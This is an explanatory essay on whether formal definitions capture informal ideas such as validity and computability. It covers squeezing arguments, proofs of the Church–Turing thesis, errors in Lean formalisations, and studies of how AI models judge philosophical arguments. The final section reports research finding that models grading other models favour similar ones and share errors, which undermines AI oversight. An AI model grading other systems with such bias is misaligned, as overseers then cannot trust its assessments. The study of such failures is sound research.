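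Computer scientists have described quantum computers as Turing machines, as circuits, and as systems that change slowly from one state to another, and these models also agree about what takes polynomial time. If the conjectures are right, there are two groups of definitions of efficient computation, and the definitions within each group agree with each other, much as they do for randomness. But here, if we want to know what real computers could do efficiently, we can choose between the groups by finding out whether physics allows large, reliable quantum computers and trying to build them.

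Checking whether definitions are equivalent can reveal that one of them allows too much, as an early definition of quantum Turing machines illustrates. In 1993 Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani let the amplitudes be any numbers. Someone could therefore build the answers to the halting problem into a machine by choosing an amplitude whose digits record which Turing machines halt. Leonard Adleman, Jonathan DeMarrais and Ming-Deh Huang proved that such machines could solve uncountably many problems in polynomial time, including problems that no ordinary Turing machine can solve.

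Bernstein and Vazirani's 1993 definition of a quantum computer allowed amplitudes that no computer can calculate, so their machines could compute functions that Turing's could not. Nobody concluded that quantum physics had refuted the Church–Turing thesis. In the 1997 version of their paper, Bernstein and Vazirani allowed only amplitudes that a computer can calculate efficiently, and their machines then computed the same functions as Turing's. According to Chen, this episode led Shor to ask whether a mathematical definition can be wrong. The 1993 definition was wrong in the sense that it was meant to describe what a quantum computer could do, and nobody could set the amplitudes to numbers they had no way of calculating.

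## Can a proof show that a formal definition captures an informal idea?

Kreisel, who asked how anyone could exclude a systematic error, found a way to do so in at least one case. His *squeezing argument* places an informal concept between two exact ones, one narrower and one broader. This doesn't always tell us much. Peter Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, notes that every man over seven feet is tall and every tall man is over five feet, which doesn't settle who is tall among men between those heights. But sometimes mathematicians can prove that the two exact concepts have the same extension, and then the informal concept must have that extension too.

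### Kreisel's argument about validity

Kreisel published the argument in a 1967 paper, which Dean and Kurokawa treat as the standard source for it in *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021). The informal concept was logical validity. A sentence of first-order logic is valid if it is true whatever things exist and whatever its non-logical words mean.

For example, "if someone likes everyone, then everyone has someone who likes them" is valid, but the same sentence with its halves swapped is not. The swapped sentence is false if it is about whole numbers and "likes" means "is greater than", because every number has a number greater than it, but no number is greater than all of them.

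Logicians define validity exactly, using *set-theoretic structures*. A structure consists of a set of things and a choice of what each name and predicate stands for. For example, the whole numbers with "greater than" form a structure. A sentence is formally valid if it is true in every structure.

This definition might be too broad. In standard set theory there is no set of all sets, so the universe of sets is too big to be a structure. Perhaps some sentence is true in every structure but false about the universe of sets. Such a sentence would be formally valid without being true under every interpretation. We can't rule out this possibility by trying examples.

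Eastaugh (2026), in *From foundations to applications*, lays out Kreisel's argument in three premises:

1. If we can derive a sentence by the rules of first-order logic, it is valid. (*Informal judgment*)
2. If a sentence is valid, it is true in every set-theoretic structure. (*Informal judgment*)
3. If a sentence is true in every set-theoretic structure, we can derive it by the rules of first-order logic. (*Theorem: Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929*)

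So the valid sentences, the derivable sentences and the sentences true in every structure are the same.

To accept the first premise, we have to judge that none of the rules leads from truth to falsehood. For example, one rule lets us go from "A and B" to "A". There are only a few rules, and once we accept each of them, a simple induction extends the judgment to derivations of any length. The second premise is even easier to accept, because a structure is just one way of interpreting the sentence.

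Suppose a sentence is false about the universe of sets. Then it isn't valid, so we can't derive it, and by Gödel's completeness theorem it is also false in some ordinary structure. Therefore no sentence can be true in every ordinary structure but false about the universe of sets.

Peter Smith gives a version that assumes even less. The proof of Gödel's theorem shows that if we can't derive an argument's conclusion from its premises, then we can interpret the argument as being about whole numbers so that its premises are true and its conclusion is false. So we only need to agree that an argument isn't valid if it fails for whole numbers, and we don't need a view about enormous sets.

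Kreisel's argument does, however, require accepting non-computable sets, because it relies on Gödel's theorem. Eastaugh points out that the theorem is equivalent, given some weak axioms, to the principle that every infinite tree of 0s and 1s has an infinite path. Stephen Kleene found a tree of this kind that a computer can generate but in which no computer can trace an infinite path. Someone who believed only in computable sets would therefore have to reject Gödel's theorem, and Kreisel's argument with it, though few mathematicians are that strict.

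### Which idea of validity did Kreisel capture?

The philosopher Hartry Field thought Kreisel had shown that the formal definition matches our intuitive notion of validity. Peter Smith thinks this overstates what the argument can do, because people's intuitions don't settle whether some inferences are valid. One example is the inference from "the cup contains some water" to "the cup contains some H₂O". If water has to be H₂O, the premise can't be true without the conclusion, but the inference doesn't look like a matter of logic.

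People also disagree about what follows from a contradiction. The standard rules let us derive "the moon is made of cheese" from "it is raining and it isn't raining". Logicians who think premises must be relevant to a conclusion reject this inference, so they would deny that everything derivable by those rules is valid.

Smith separates three levels:

- a jumble of intuitions about what follows from what
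- an informal but tidier notion, on which an argument is valid if no reinterpretation of its non-logical words makes its premises true and its conclusion false
- exact definitions, such as truth in every structure

He thinks that Kreisel's argument connects the tidier notion to the exact definitions, and that nobody could connect the jumble to them, because it can be tidied in several ways. The argument is still impressive on this reading, because it shows that the tidier notion has a precise extension. That notion leaves a lot unsaid, including how big a collection of things we may talk about, which might have made its extension vague.

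### Three ways to prove the Church–Turing thesis

Mathematicians can prove things about effective calculability, even though it is a vague, intuitive notion. They have proved, for instance, that some effectively calculable functions aren't primitive recursive, and Smith observes that textbooks call this a theorem. Kleene thought that the notion's vagueness made the Church–Turing thesis impossible to prove, but vagueness by itself doesn't rule out a proof.

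Wilfried Sieg started from Turing's analysis of a person calculating on paper, whom Sieg calls a *computor*. He turned Turing's limits on what such a person can see, remember and change in one step into axioms, and proved that a Turing machine can compute anything a computor can. His argument relies on the informal premise that people who calculate by rote satisfy the axioms. This is partly a claim about human eyesight and memory, which is why Copeland and Shagrir say it lies outside mathematics.

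Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*, wanted axioms that didn't depend on how people write things down. They found Turing's argument overwhelming as a whole but weaker in some details. For example, how do we know that a person could replace every diagram or table they use with a string of symbols, without changing what they can calculate? They proposed four postulates, which in simplified form are:

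1. An algorithm goes through a series of separate states, and each state determines the next.
2. Each state is a mathematical structure. What matters is how the things in it are related, and not what they are.
3. There is a fixed, finite list of expressions whose values determine every step.
4. At the start, the only operations available are ones that are undeniably computable.

Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers illustrates the third postulate. We replace the pair (a, b) with b and the remainder when we divide a by b, and stop when the second number is 0. Starting from 48 and 18, we get (18, 12), (12, 6) and (6, 0), so the answer is 6. However big the numbers are, each step depends only on a, b, the remainder and whether b is 0.

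By contrast, no algorithm may calculate a tower of powers of height n in a single step, unless this is one of the operations it started with. The expression for the tower gets longer as n grows, so no finite list can include the expressions for every n. The algorithm has to build the tower over many steps.

Yuri Gurevich had already proved that any algorithm satisfying the first three postulates behaves, step by step, like a program made of finitely many commands of the form "if these things are equal, change this value to that one". Dershowitz and Gurevich proved that an algorithm that also satisfies the fourth postulate can compute only recursive functions.

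The informal premise is that every effective method satisfies all four postulates. Dershowitz and Gurevich consider the third the critical one because it makes individual steps effective. The fourth also has some informal content, since an algorithm that uses things other than numbers, such as strings of letters, must have starting operations that match recursive operations on numbers under some coding. Church assumed in 1936 that every step was recursive, whereas Dershowitz and Gurevich assume this only about the operations an algorithm starts with and prove the rest.

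Their postulates exclude algorithms that toss coins, exchange messages with other computers or do an unlimited number of things at once. This is reasonable if we want to prove what Church and Turing claimed in 1936, but the proof therefore doesn't cover everything computer scientists now call an algorithm.

Saul Kripke took a different route, which Copeland and Shagrir describe. He treated a calculation as a kind of deduction. Suppose the instructions for doubling a number are D(0) = 0 and D(n + 1) = D(n) + 2. Someone who uses them to work out D(3) is deducing "D(3) = 6" from the instructions and some elementary arithmetic. The argument then goes:

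1. Every calculation is a mathematical deduction.
2. We can express every mathematical deduction as a valid argument in first-order logic. Kripke calls this *Hilbert's thesis*.
3. By Gödel's completeness theorem, we can derive the conclusion of every such argument by the rules of first-order logic.
4. A Turing machine can find any such derivation, because it can go through all possible derivations one by one. To calculate D(3), it searches until it finds a derivation that ends in "D(3) =" followed by a number.

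The third and fourth steps are theorems, so most of the informal content is in Hilbert's thesis. Copeland and Shagrir object that Kripke only deduced one unprovable thesis from another. This is true, but we have separate evidence for Hilbert's thesis. The usual axioms of set theory are written in first-order logic, and mathematicians have found that nearly all ordinary mathematics can be expressed in set theory. They did most of this work without thinking about what people can calculate by rote.

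### Squeezing the computable functions

Peter Smith (2010) applies Kreisel's method to Church's thesis in *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again*. One direction is easy to prove, because a person can calculate any recursive function by following a Turing machine's table.

For the other side, Smith needs an exact condition that every effectively calculable function meets. He uses a very general kind of procedure that Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspensky described in the 1950s. The workspace is a network of cells joined by arrows, rather than a tape, with a limit on how many arrows leave each cell. At each step, the procedure may replace one patch of the network with another, including the arrows, and then move to a patch nearby. Each procedure has fixed limits on patch size and move length, but these can be as large as we like.

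This is too broad as a definition of working by rote. As Smith says, the patches could be the size of a galaxy, and nobody could rewrite a galaxy of symbols in one simple step. But the argument only requires a condition that covers every rote method, so it doesn't matter if the condition covers other methods too. A method would fall outside it only if, for example, it used infinitely many different symbols or made jumps so long that a person of limited ability couldn't keep track of where they led.

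The last part is a theorem. We can represent the whole network at any moment by a single number, and a primitive recursive function gives this number for any input and any step. To find the procedure's answer, we look for the first step at which it has stopped and decode the result. A function calculated this way is recursive, so the two exact conditions have the same extension.

Smith adds that the limits can grow during the calculation, provided that some primitive recursive function bounds them. So the theorem would still hold if people could take in more symbols at each step, even if the number doubled every time. Turing assumed that there is a limit to how much a person can see at once, but he could have assumed much less, which makes the informal premise very hard to deny.

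### Does the doubt just move to the premises?

The mathematician Timothy Chow doesn't think squeezing arguments prove anything about informal concepts by mathematics alone. Chow (2016), in a message titled *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, says that the mathematical part covers only exactly defined sets. To conclude something about the informal concept, we have to affirm that it lies between two of these sets, and he says that this step "is not mathematical".

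Smith would probably accept most of this. He claims only that his argument deserves to be called a proof as much as the textbook proof about primitive recursive functions does. That proof also relies on a judgment that we can calculate a certain function by rote. Copeland and Shagrir agree with Turing that the thesis isn't mathematically provable, but they think the arguments for it are more than enough to establish it. Much of this dispute is therefore about what to call a proof, and it makes little difference to how confident anyone should be in the thesis.

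Some people reject the conclusion. *In Defense of the Unprovability of the Church-Turing Thesis* replies to Smith, and one of its authors has argued that the thesis is false because human minds can easily do things that no Turing machine can. But this would refute the thesis only if minds did those things by rote.

Dershowitz and Gurevich think it is useful to move the doubt from the thesis to the postulates. Post wanted logicians to keep verifying Church's hypothesis, and in their view this work can now focus on the individual postulates. Anyone who believes that an effective method can compute a non-recursive function has to reject at least one postulate, so the two sides can argue about that postulate. A critic can fairly easily look for a method whose single steps depend on an unlimited amount of information, but would find it hard to know where to start looking for a counterexample to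 the whole thesis.

To rely on an argument with several premises, a person has to be confident that all of them are true. If someone is 95% sure of each of the four postulates, and their doubts are unrelated, they should be only about 81% sure that all four are true. The argument won't make them much surer of the thesis than that, although they may have other evidence for it.

Breaking a claim into premises therefore helps most when each premise is nearly certain. Kreisel's premises seem to be nearly certain for anyone who has settled on the tidier notion of validity. Smith's premise about procedures comes close because he made it so weak.

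### Was there a fixed idea to capture?

All these arguments assume that the informal concept has a definite extension, or at least that the premises are definitely true of it. In the 1940s, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave a reason to doubt this. He said that most everyday concepts have *open texture*, meaning that our past use of a word doesn't determine how to apply it in every possible case. We recognise cats easily, but our past use of "cat" doesn't settle whether an animal that looked like a cat would be one if it suddenly grew to an enormous size or came back to life after dying.

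Stewart Shapiro argues that computability had open texture too. In his view, logicians in the 1930s partly decided where to draw the concept's boundary, rather than only discovering it, much as mathematicians working on Euler's formula decided what to count as a polyhedron. If he is right, the Church–Turing thesis is closer to one of Carnap's explications than most people who accept it think, and Church was less wrong to call it a definition than Post thought.

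Gödel thought the opposite, that Turing had helped logicians see clearly a sharp concept that was there all along.

Smith takes a position in between. He agrees that the everyday idea of what we "can compute" is too loose to have a definite extension. It doesn't settle whether we mean people or machines, or whether to include calculations that would take longer than the age of the universe. But he thinks the extension is fixed once we specify that we mean what a person of limited ability could compute by following simple instructions, with as much time and paper as they need.

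This seems right about the question Church and Turing wanted to answer. Hilbert had asked for a procedure that uses finitely many operations, but set no limit on how many. So logicians had already made the most important decisions before anyone proposed a formal definition. Open texture is therefore a better objection to the claim that Turing captured what everyone has always meant by "computable".

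Michael Rescorla accepts the thesis but raises a different problem in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability* (2016). Turing machines work on symbols, not numbers. He argues that to say which function on numbers a machine computes, we need a rule that connects symbols to numbers, and that this rule must be computable. Otherwise, we could write the number n as a row of n strokes and add a star if the nth Turing machine eventually stops. A machine could then solve the halting problem by looking for the star. But if we require the rule to be computable, we are using the concept we were trying to analyse.

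Dershowitz and Gurevich also warn about what a "sufficiently malevolent encoding" can do. They require the coding of the ordinary numbers to be recursive, an exact condition that avoids using the informal concept. But someone who wants an analysis of what "computable" means could still ask why recursive codings are the acceptable ones. Rescorla's objection does less damage to squeezing arguments, because Smith claims only that two concepts have the same extension. This can be true even if neither explains the other. For example, "has a heart" doesn't explain "has kidneys", even if every animal with one has the other.

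### When a computer checks the proof

Mathematicians now face a small version of this problem whenever they use a *proof assistant*. The best known is Lean, a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough that a computer can check every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, unless the checker has a bug. But the computer doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician had in mind.

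A translator can easily get the formal statement wrong. In Lean, the natural numbers have no negatives, so taking a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. Since 0 − 1 = 0, anyone can prove that some natural number n satisfies n − 1 = n. A translator can also accidentally include conditions that contradict each other. If a theorem is about whole numbers that are less than 5 and greater than 7, any conclusion follows, because there are no such numbers.

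AI systems can now write both the formal statement and the proof, so these mistakes matter more. In 2025 Azim Ospanov, Farzan Farnia and Roozbeh Yousefzadeh examined miniF2F, a set of 488 mathematics problems that researchers use to test AI provers. Each problem has an ordinary statement and a formal one. They found that the two didn't match for more than half the problems.

They also had AI systems translate each problem into Lean and then prove it, and counted a success only if the proof answered the original question. The best combination of systems succeeded about 36% of the time, although researchers had reported success rates of 97% for translation and 69% for proof. Correcting the problems raised the best result to 70%, so errors in the test had caused much of the shortfall. The shortfall wasn't visible in the published scores because researchers had measured translation and proof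 separately.

A misstated problem can also make an AI system look more successful than it is. In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave one of Paul Erdős's problems, about sums of powers, to Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic. We start with some whole numbers d, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. For example, 3, 4 and 7 give 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Can we make every large enough number by adding powers of these numbers, using each power at most once? Aristotle found a proof and Lean accepted it. Some people announced that AI had solved a problem open for almost 30 years.

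But the problem in this form is easy, because it allows the power d⁰ = 1:

1. Put all the powers in order, with a separate 1 for each d. For 3, 4 and 7 the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16.
2. Let x be the next power on the list. For each d, the powers of d before x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), so all the powers before x add up to at least x − 1.
3. Suppose that we can already make every number up to the total of the powers before x. That total is at least x − 1, so when we add x to each of those numbers, we extend the range without leaving a gap.
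4. We can repeat this forever, so we can make every number.

In 1996 Erdős and three colleagues asked a harder question, in which the small powers, including 1, can't be used and the numbers have no common factor. Erdős left this restriction out when he described the problem elsewhere. The harder question was still open when Aristotle proved the easy version.

People who use Lean have some ways to catch such errors. They can read the statement, which may be ten lines long even if the proof is ten thousand. They also have to check the definitions it uses. They can test a definition by using it to prove simple facts, such as that 7 is prime and 1 isn't. They can also have two people or AI systems translate a problem separately, and use Lean to check that the translations are equivalent. That wouldn't have helped with Erdős's problem if both translators had started from the version with the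 missing restriction.

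## How well do AI systems argue about concepts, and can people judge the results?

A computer can check every step of a proof that an AI system writes in Lean, but a person has to judge whether the system's definition of friendship or objection to an ethical theory is any good. Researchers have begun to measure how well AI systems do this second kind of work, but the measurements are only as reliable as the graders' judgment.

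### The Counterexample Game

Philosophy graduate students sometimes play a game in which one person defines a concept, another looks for a counterexample, and the first tries to repair the definition. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models play it. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote simple definitions of 20 concepts, half of them nouns such as "friend" and half verbs such as "forgive". One copy of a model described a case that the definition got wrong, another copy revised the definition, and they repeated this over multiple rounds.

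In one version, Claude Opus 4.5 played both sides for 10 rounds. In the other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. Each version had six games for each concept. In three, the models could see all earlier rounds, and in the other three they saw only the current definition.

A counterexample is valid if the definition wrongly includes or excludes the case it describes. Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students judged 60 counterexamples from rounds 1, 3 and 5 of Opus's games, without knowing which round each came from. Opus judged the same counterexamples. The people accepted 32% on average, and Opus accepted 60%.

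One of the definitions was "a game is an activity done for fun". Opus's counterexample was a professional poker player who is under stress and isn't enjoying himself. He is still playing a game, so the definition is too narrow, and all five people and Opus accepted the counterexample. We could try to repair the definition by calling a game the kind of activity people usually do for fun, but then watching television would be a game.

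Another counterexample to a definition of "game" was children playing make-believe with no fixed rules. Opus accepted it, saying that developmental psychologists and game theorists count make-believe as a game. Four of the five people rejected it because they didn't think make-believe without rules was a game, and the fifth said only that calling it a game was plausible. If the four were right, changing the definition to include make-believe would have made the definition worse.

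### How far the judges agreed

The five people often disagreed with each other too. Any two of them gave the same verdict on between 57% and 78% of the counterexamples, but two people who each accepted 32% of the cases at random would agree on 56% by chance, both accepting 10% and both rejecting 46%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If two people agree on a proportion p of the cases, and would agree on a proportion q by luck, then

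κ = (p − q) / (1 − q)

Kappa is 0 if two people agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 if they always agree. If chance alone would produce agreement 56% of the time, two people who agree 68% of the time have a kappa of about 0.27. The ten pairs of human judges had kappas from 0.10 to 0.38, which is low for people who mostly work in the same philosophy department.

In one case that divided the judges, a mother tells her child, "You left the milk out again." "Accuse" was defined as saying that someone did something wrong. The mother seems to be accusing the child, but she doesn't say that leaving the milk out is wrong. Three of the five judges thought this was a valid counterexample, one thought the definition already covered it, and one thought the definition was ambiguous.

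Opus agreed with the majority of the people 68% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42, so by this measure it was about as good a judge as any of them. But in 96 of the 108 cases where Opus and one of the five people gave different verdicts on a counterexample, Opus was the one that accepted it. A majority vote can reduce errors when judges make unrelated mistakes. Consulting Opus more often wouldn't help in the same way, because it would probably accept too many counterexamples again.

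Opus had also written the 60 counterexamples, so it may have judged them too leniently because they were its own. Nobody can tell from this experiment, because the people didn't judge any counterexamples by the other models.

### What happened after fifty rounds

In the long games, the definitions grew from an average of 11 words to 95 without getting much better. Opus rated their accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5, and the ratings rose slightly in the first two rounds, then levelled off. Its ratings for conciseness fell from 4.9 to 1.7. Opus judged 48% of the counterexamples valid at the start and 9% by the end. The true figures are probably lower, because Opus accepts counterexamples much more readily than people do.

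The fall in valid counterexamples probably doesn't mean that the definitions were approaching perfection, because their accuracy ratings did not keep rising. Drucker and Mahowald noticed that the later definitions looked more like lists of special cases, although they had told the models not to just list exceptions.

The rules of the game may partly explain this. A philosopher can reject a bad counterexample, but the repairing model was instructed to revise the definition. Opus judged only 21% of the counterexamples in the long games to be valid, so most of the revisions probably addressed faults that didn't exist. It would be interesting to test models that could refuse to revise.

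Seeing the earlier rounds didn't help. In Opus's own games, 35% of the counterexamples were valid when it could see those rounds and 36% when it couldn't. Some definitions also went back and forth. The requirement that an expert understand principles, and not only know facts, appeared or disappeared about four times in a typical ten-round game. By contrast, nearly every definition of "forgive" required giving up resentment.

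Opus's counterexamples worked much more often against some concepts than others. It judged 55% of its counterexamples to definitions of "neighbour" valid, but only 12% for "mistake", and the results were fairly similar from one game to the next. Some of these concepts may not have a short, exact definition. Wittgenstein used "game" as his example of a word whose uses share no single feature.

Drucker and Mahowald contrast the models with human philosophers, who they think do improve their definitions over long periods. They acknowledge that a fair comparison would require people to follow the same rules, which nobody has tried. After Gettier, philosophers also proposed dozens of repairs to the definition of knowledge without agreeing on one, so the models' failure may be due more to the method than to the models.

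The accuracy ratings are the weakest part of the evidence because they all came from Opus. If Opus wrongly counted make-believe as a game, it would have marked down a definition of "game" that correctly excluded it. The five people judged only counterexamples, so we don't know whether they would have seen more or less improvement in the definitions than Opus did.

### Are arguments easier to judge than conclusions?

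Cooper and colleagues think it is easier to evaluate an argument than to decide whether its conclusion is true. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, and Bob objects that it breaks down when the total amount of happiness is infinite. Without knowing whether utilitarianism is true, we can see that Bob's objection is a real problem for some versions of it, and that the objection would hardly matter if Alice had said she was only talking about finite cases.

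They collected 442 short texts that each defend a position, on subjects such as ethics, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety, and 951 critiques of those texts. Models wrote about half of the critiques. The researchers then scored each critique from 0 to 1 in several ways, which included:

- *centrality*, or how much it would hurt the position if the claims under attack were false
- *strength*, or how far the critique succeeds in refuting those claims
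- *correctness*, or how much of what the critique says is true
- *clarity*, or how well a careful reader can tell what it means
- an *overall* score

A typical rating took 5 to 15 minutes even when both texts were short.

One of the positions is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts, which Hume is usually taken to have said is impossible:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
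2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to the first critique, this argument doesn't get from "is" to "ought", because the first premise already contains an "ought". Three of the researchers gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. The premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone who thinks nobody has any moral obligations could accept it.

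Claude Opus 4 scored the same critique 0.9 and praised its point about the hidden "ought". The model had observed that the premise only describes a belief, but it didn't pursue this. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion without thinking very much.

According to another critique, the flaw is in the second premise. If Aunt Dahlia's beliefs include moral ones, then saying they are all true is partly saying that we ought to do whatever she thinks we ought to do. The researchers gave this critique scores of 0.95, 1 and 1.

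Their scores for the second critique are more questionable than those for the first. The philosopher Mark Nelson published this argument about Aunt Dahlia in 1995 as a serious counterexample to the gap between "is" and "ought". He could have replied that the second premise doesn't imply any obligations by itself, since it could be true even if Aunt Dahlia had no moral beliefs. But he would have agreed that the first critique fails, because on his view neither premise is a moral claim. So people on both sides can agree that an argument is bad while disagreeing about the conclusion, as Cooper and colleagues hoped.

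### How close do models come to the experts?

To compare two sets of ratings, the researchers calculate a *loss*, which is 0 if the ratings are identical. For a reasonably clear critique, half of the loss comes from the difference in overall scores. The largest remaining part comes from the difference in strength × centrality, because people often can't tell whether a critique is a strong attack on a minor point or a weak attack on a major one. Opus 4's ratings of the first critique of Aunt Dahlia had a loss of 0.73 against Cooper's.

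Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques herself, so the researchers mostly measured how well models matched her. They also compared GPT-5, the best model they tested, with the other people who had rated at least a hundred critiques:

| Second rater | Critiques in common with Cooper | Second rater's average loss | GPT-5's average loss on the same critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
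| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

GPT-5 consistently agreed with Cooper less than her colleagues did, though not by much. But Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner worked on the dataset with her, so they may have agreed with her partly because they had similar ideas about what makes a critique good. It would be useful to know how closely a philosopher who had never met any of them would agree with her, given the same instructions.

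The researchers also tested whether discussion brought them closer to agreement. Four of them separately rated the same 52 critiques, and two other people rated some of these. They then discussed the results for seven or eight hours, and were told not to change a score just because someone else disagreed. Each person's average loss against the group's final average was between 0.081 and 0.127 before the discussion and between 0.058 and 0.069 afterwards, compared with 0.169 for GPT-5.

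Much of this improvement may not have come from discussion. Cooper had checked most of her ratings a second time before seeing anyone else's, and this reduced her loss from 0.123 to 0.077. She could also see the best models' ratings while she checked, but she didn't think they had helped much. Large disagreements most often arose because people had interpreted the texts differently or expected different amounts of detail from a critique.

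Three large disagreements remained after the discussion. One was about a text which argues that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique compares someone born without legs to someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and suggests it would be odd to call one of them freer than the other. The overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how convincing people found the comparison. Arguments like this rely on a reader's judgment about a case, as Gettier's did, and people who don't share the judgment have little reason to score the argument highly.

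The real agreement is slightly lower than the numbers suggest, because the final average includes each person's own scores. But these people still seem to have agreed much more than the judges of the counterexamples did. They had a rubric several pages long, and they could give a doubtful critique 0.4 rather than accept or reject it. They also discussed their differences for hours. This suggests that people can judge conceptual arguments fairly consistently if they put in a lot of effort, which may be hard to keep up if AI systems produce thousands of arguments a day.

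Cooper and colleagues also point out that a model could do well on the dataset for the wrong reasons. The critiques models wrote are disproportionately weak, while the long ones the researchers wrote are almost always strong. A model that recognised the researchers' style could score quite well without following the arguments.

### Does it help to think for longer?

Many recent models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which has made them much better at mathematics and programming. Cooper and colleagues tested whether this reasoning also made them better at judging critiques. They counted how often a model ranked two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, giving more weight to pairs that Cooper had scored very differently. Lower scores are better on this measure, and GPT-5 scored 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing.

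Extra thinking made no consistent difference. It improved Claude Opus 4.1's score from 0.090 to 0.086, worsened Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at 0.111. The margins of error were about ±0.02, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

The researchers' best guess is that companies train models to reason at length mainly on problems whose answers a computer can check, and that the skill doesn't carry over to philosophy. They still believe longer reasoning can help. When they first showed models examples of good ratings, the models thought more carefully and avoided some of their mistakes.

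### Newer models

Cooper and her colleagues finished that paper in September 2025, although they only posted it in July 2026, so all the models in it are now old. In August 2026 they published results for newer ones. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combine three tests into a score out of 100:

- *Judging arguments* (60% of the score). This is a larger version of the same dataset, with 1,461 critiques.
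- *Consistency* (20%). Models give probabilities or preferences on conceptual questions, and lose marks if their answers conflict. For example, a model shouldn't think that "A and B" is more likely than A.
- *Decision theory* (20%). Models answer 407 multiple-choice questions about situations where, for example, they interact with copies of themselves.

Claude Opus 5 came first with 73.6. The best scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024 and show no sign of levelling off. The researchers estimate that a model that judged arguments as well as possible would score about 85 on the first test, because human ratings are not perfectly consistent. With full marks on the other two tests, its overall score would be 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

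Only the first test measures how well models judge contested arguments. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the 407 questions about decision theory as having objectively correct answers. The researchers left another 130 questions out of the index because they concern attitudes, such as views on what to do in Newcomb's problem, which decision theorists have argued about since 1969. Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the 407 right, but that score doesn't measure how well it could settle the argument over Newcomb's problem. Consistency doesn't measure this either, since a model's answers can be perfectly consistent and all wrong.

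Epoch AI explains that the score on the first test is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' ratings, multiplied by 100. Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques, and for most of them hers is the only human rating. A model that judged arguments better than she does would lose marks whenever it was right and she was wrong, so the test can show that models are getting closer to her ability but not that one has exceeded it.

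The index doesn't yet measure how well models write their own arguments, though the researchers hope to add this. They ran every model at its maximum effort, so we can't tell from the results whether newer models benefit from thinking longer. Two of the six authors work at Anthropic, which makes the model that ranked first. A second set of ratings from people with no connection to the project would be useful, though the affiliation is no reason to assume the ranking is wrong.

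Other researchers have begun to use the dataset, but they can't yet reproduce its published results exactly. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that the original prompt for the full set of ratings isn't public, so the researchers had to write their own, and their losses aren't comparable with the published ones. The limit on answer length also matters, because at 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, one of their models usually ran out of space before it had finished reasoning. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, which announced an early version, also warned that only a small minority of the entries were about AI safety or decision theory, the subjects the dataset's team cared about most.

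### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Asking several models protects much less well against error if they all tend to make the same mistakes, just as several definitions of a concept can share an error.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set of tests, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, two models that were both wrong matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

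Models from the same company were more alike, but more accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. The most extreme pair was a model from Google and one from a company called Writer. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of those. Kim and colleagues found no publicly stated connection between the two, so someone who consulted both would have had no obvious way to know how similar their answers were likely to be.

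Models can make the same mistakes for reasons other than a shared source. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and if the official answer is wrong, all the models that answer correctly will seem to make the same error.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity between models in a way that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their accuracy alone makes them agree often. The researchers removed this effect with a formula of the same form as Cohen's kappa, and also accounted for how confident the models were in each answer. Among 130 models, the more capable ones were more similar to each other, even when the comparison included only models from different developers.

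They also asked nine models to mark other models' written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. The markers tended to give higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but 67% of those from one of Meta's Llama models. On the multiple-choice version, which had a key, the smaller Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%.

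Neither study covers conceptual questions that lack an official answer. The tests include some philosophy, but only as exam questions that have one. Both groups of researchers leave open-ended answers to future work.

The closest either study comes to a conceptual question is an experiment by Kim and colleagues, who had 20 models rate how well people's CVs matched various jobs. The researchers also rated some of the matches themselves. When one model's rating was higher than the human rating, the other models' ratings tended to be higher too. But if the human rater had underrated a good candidate, every model that judged the candidate correctly would also have given a higher rating. Without another way to find out how good the candidate was, we can't tell whether the models shared an error or the human rater made one.

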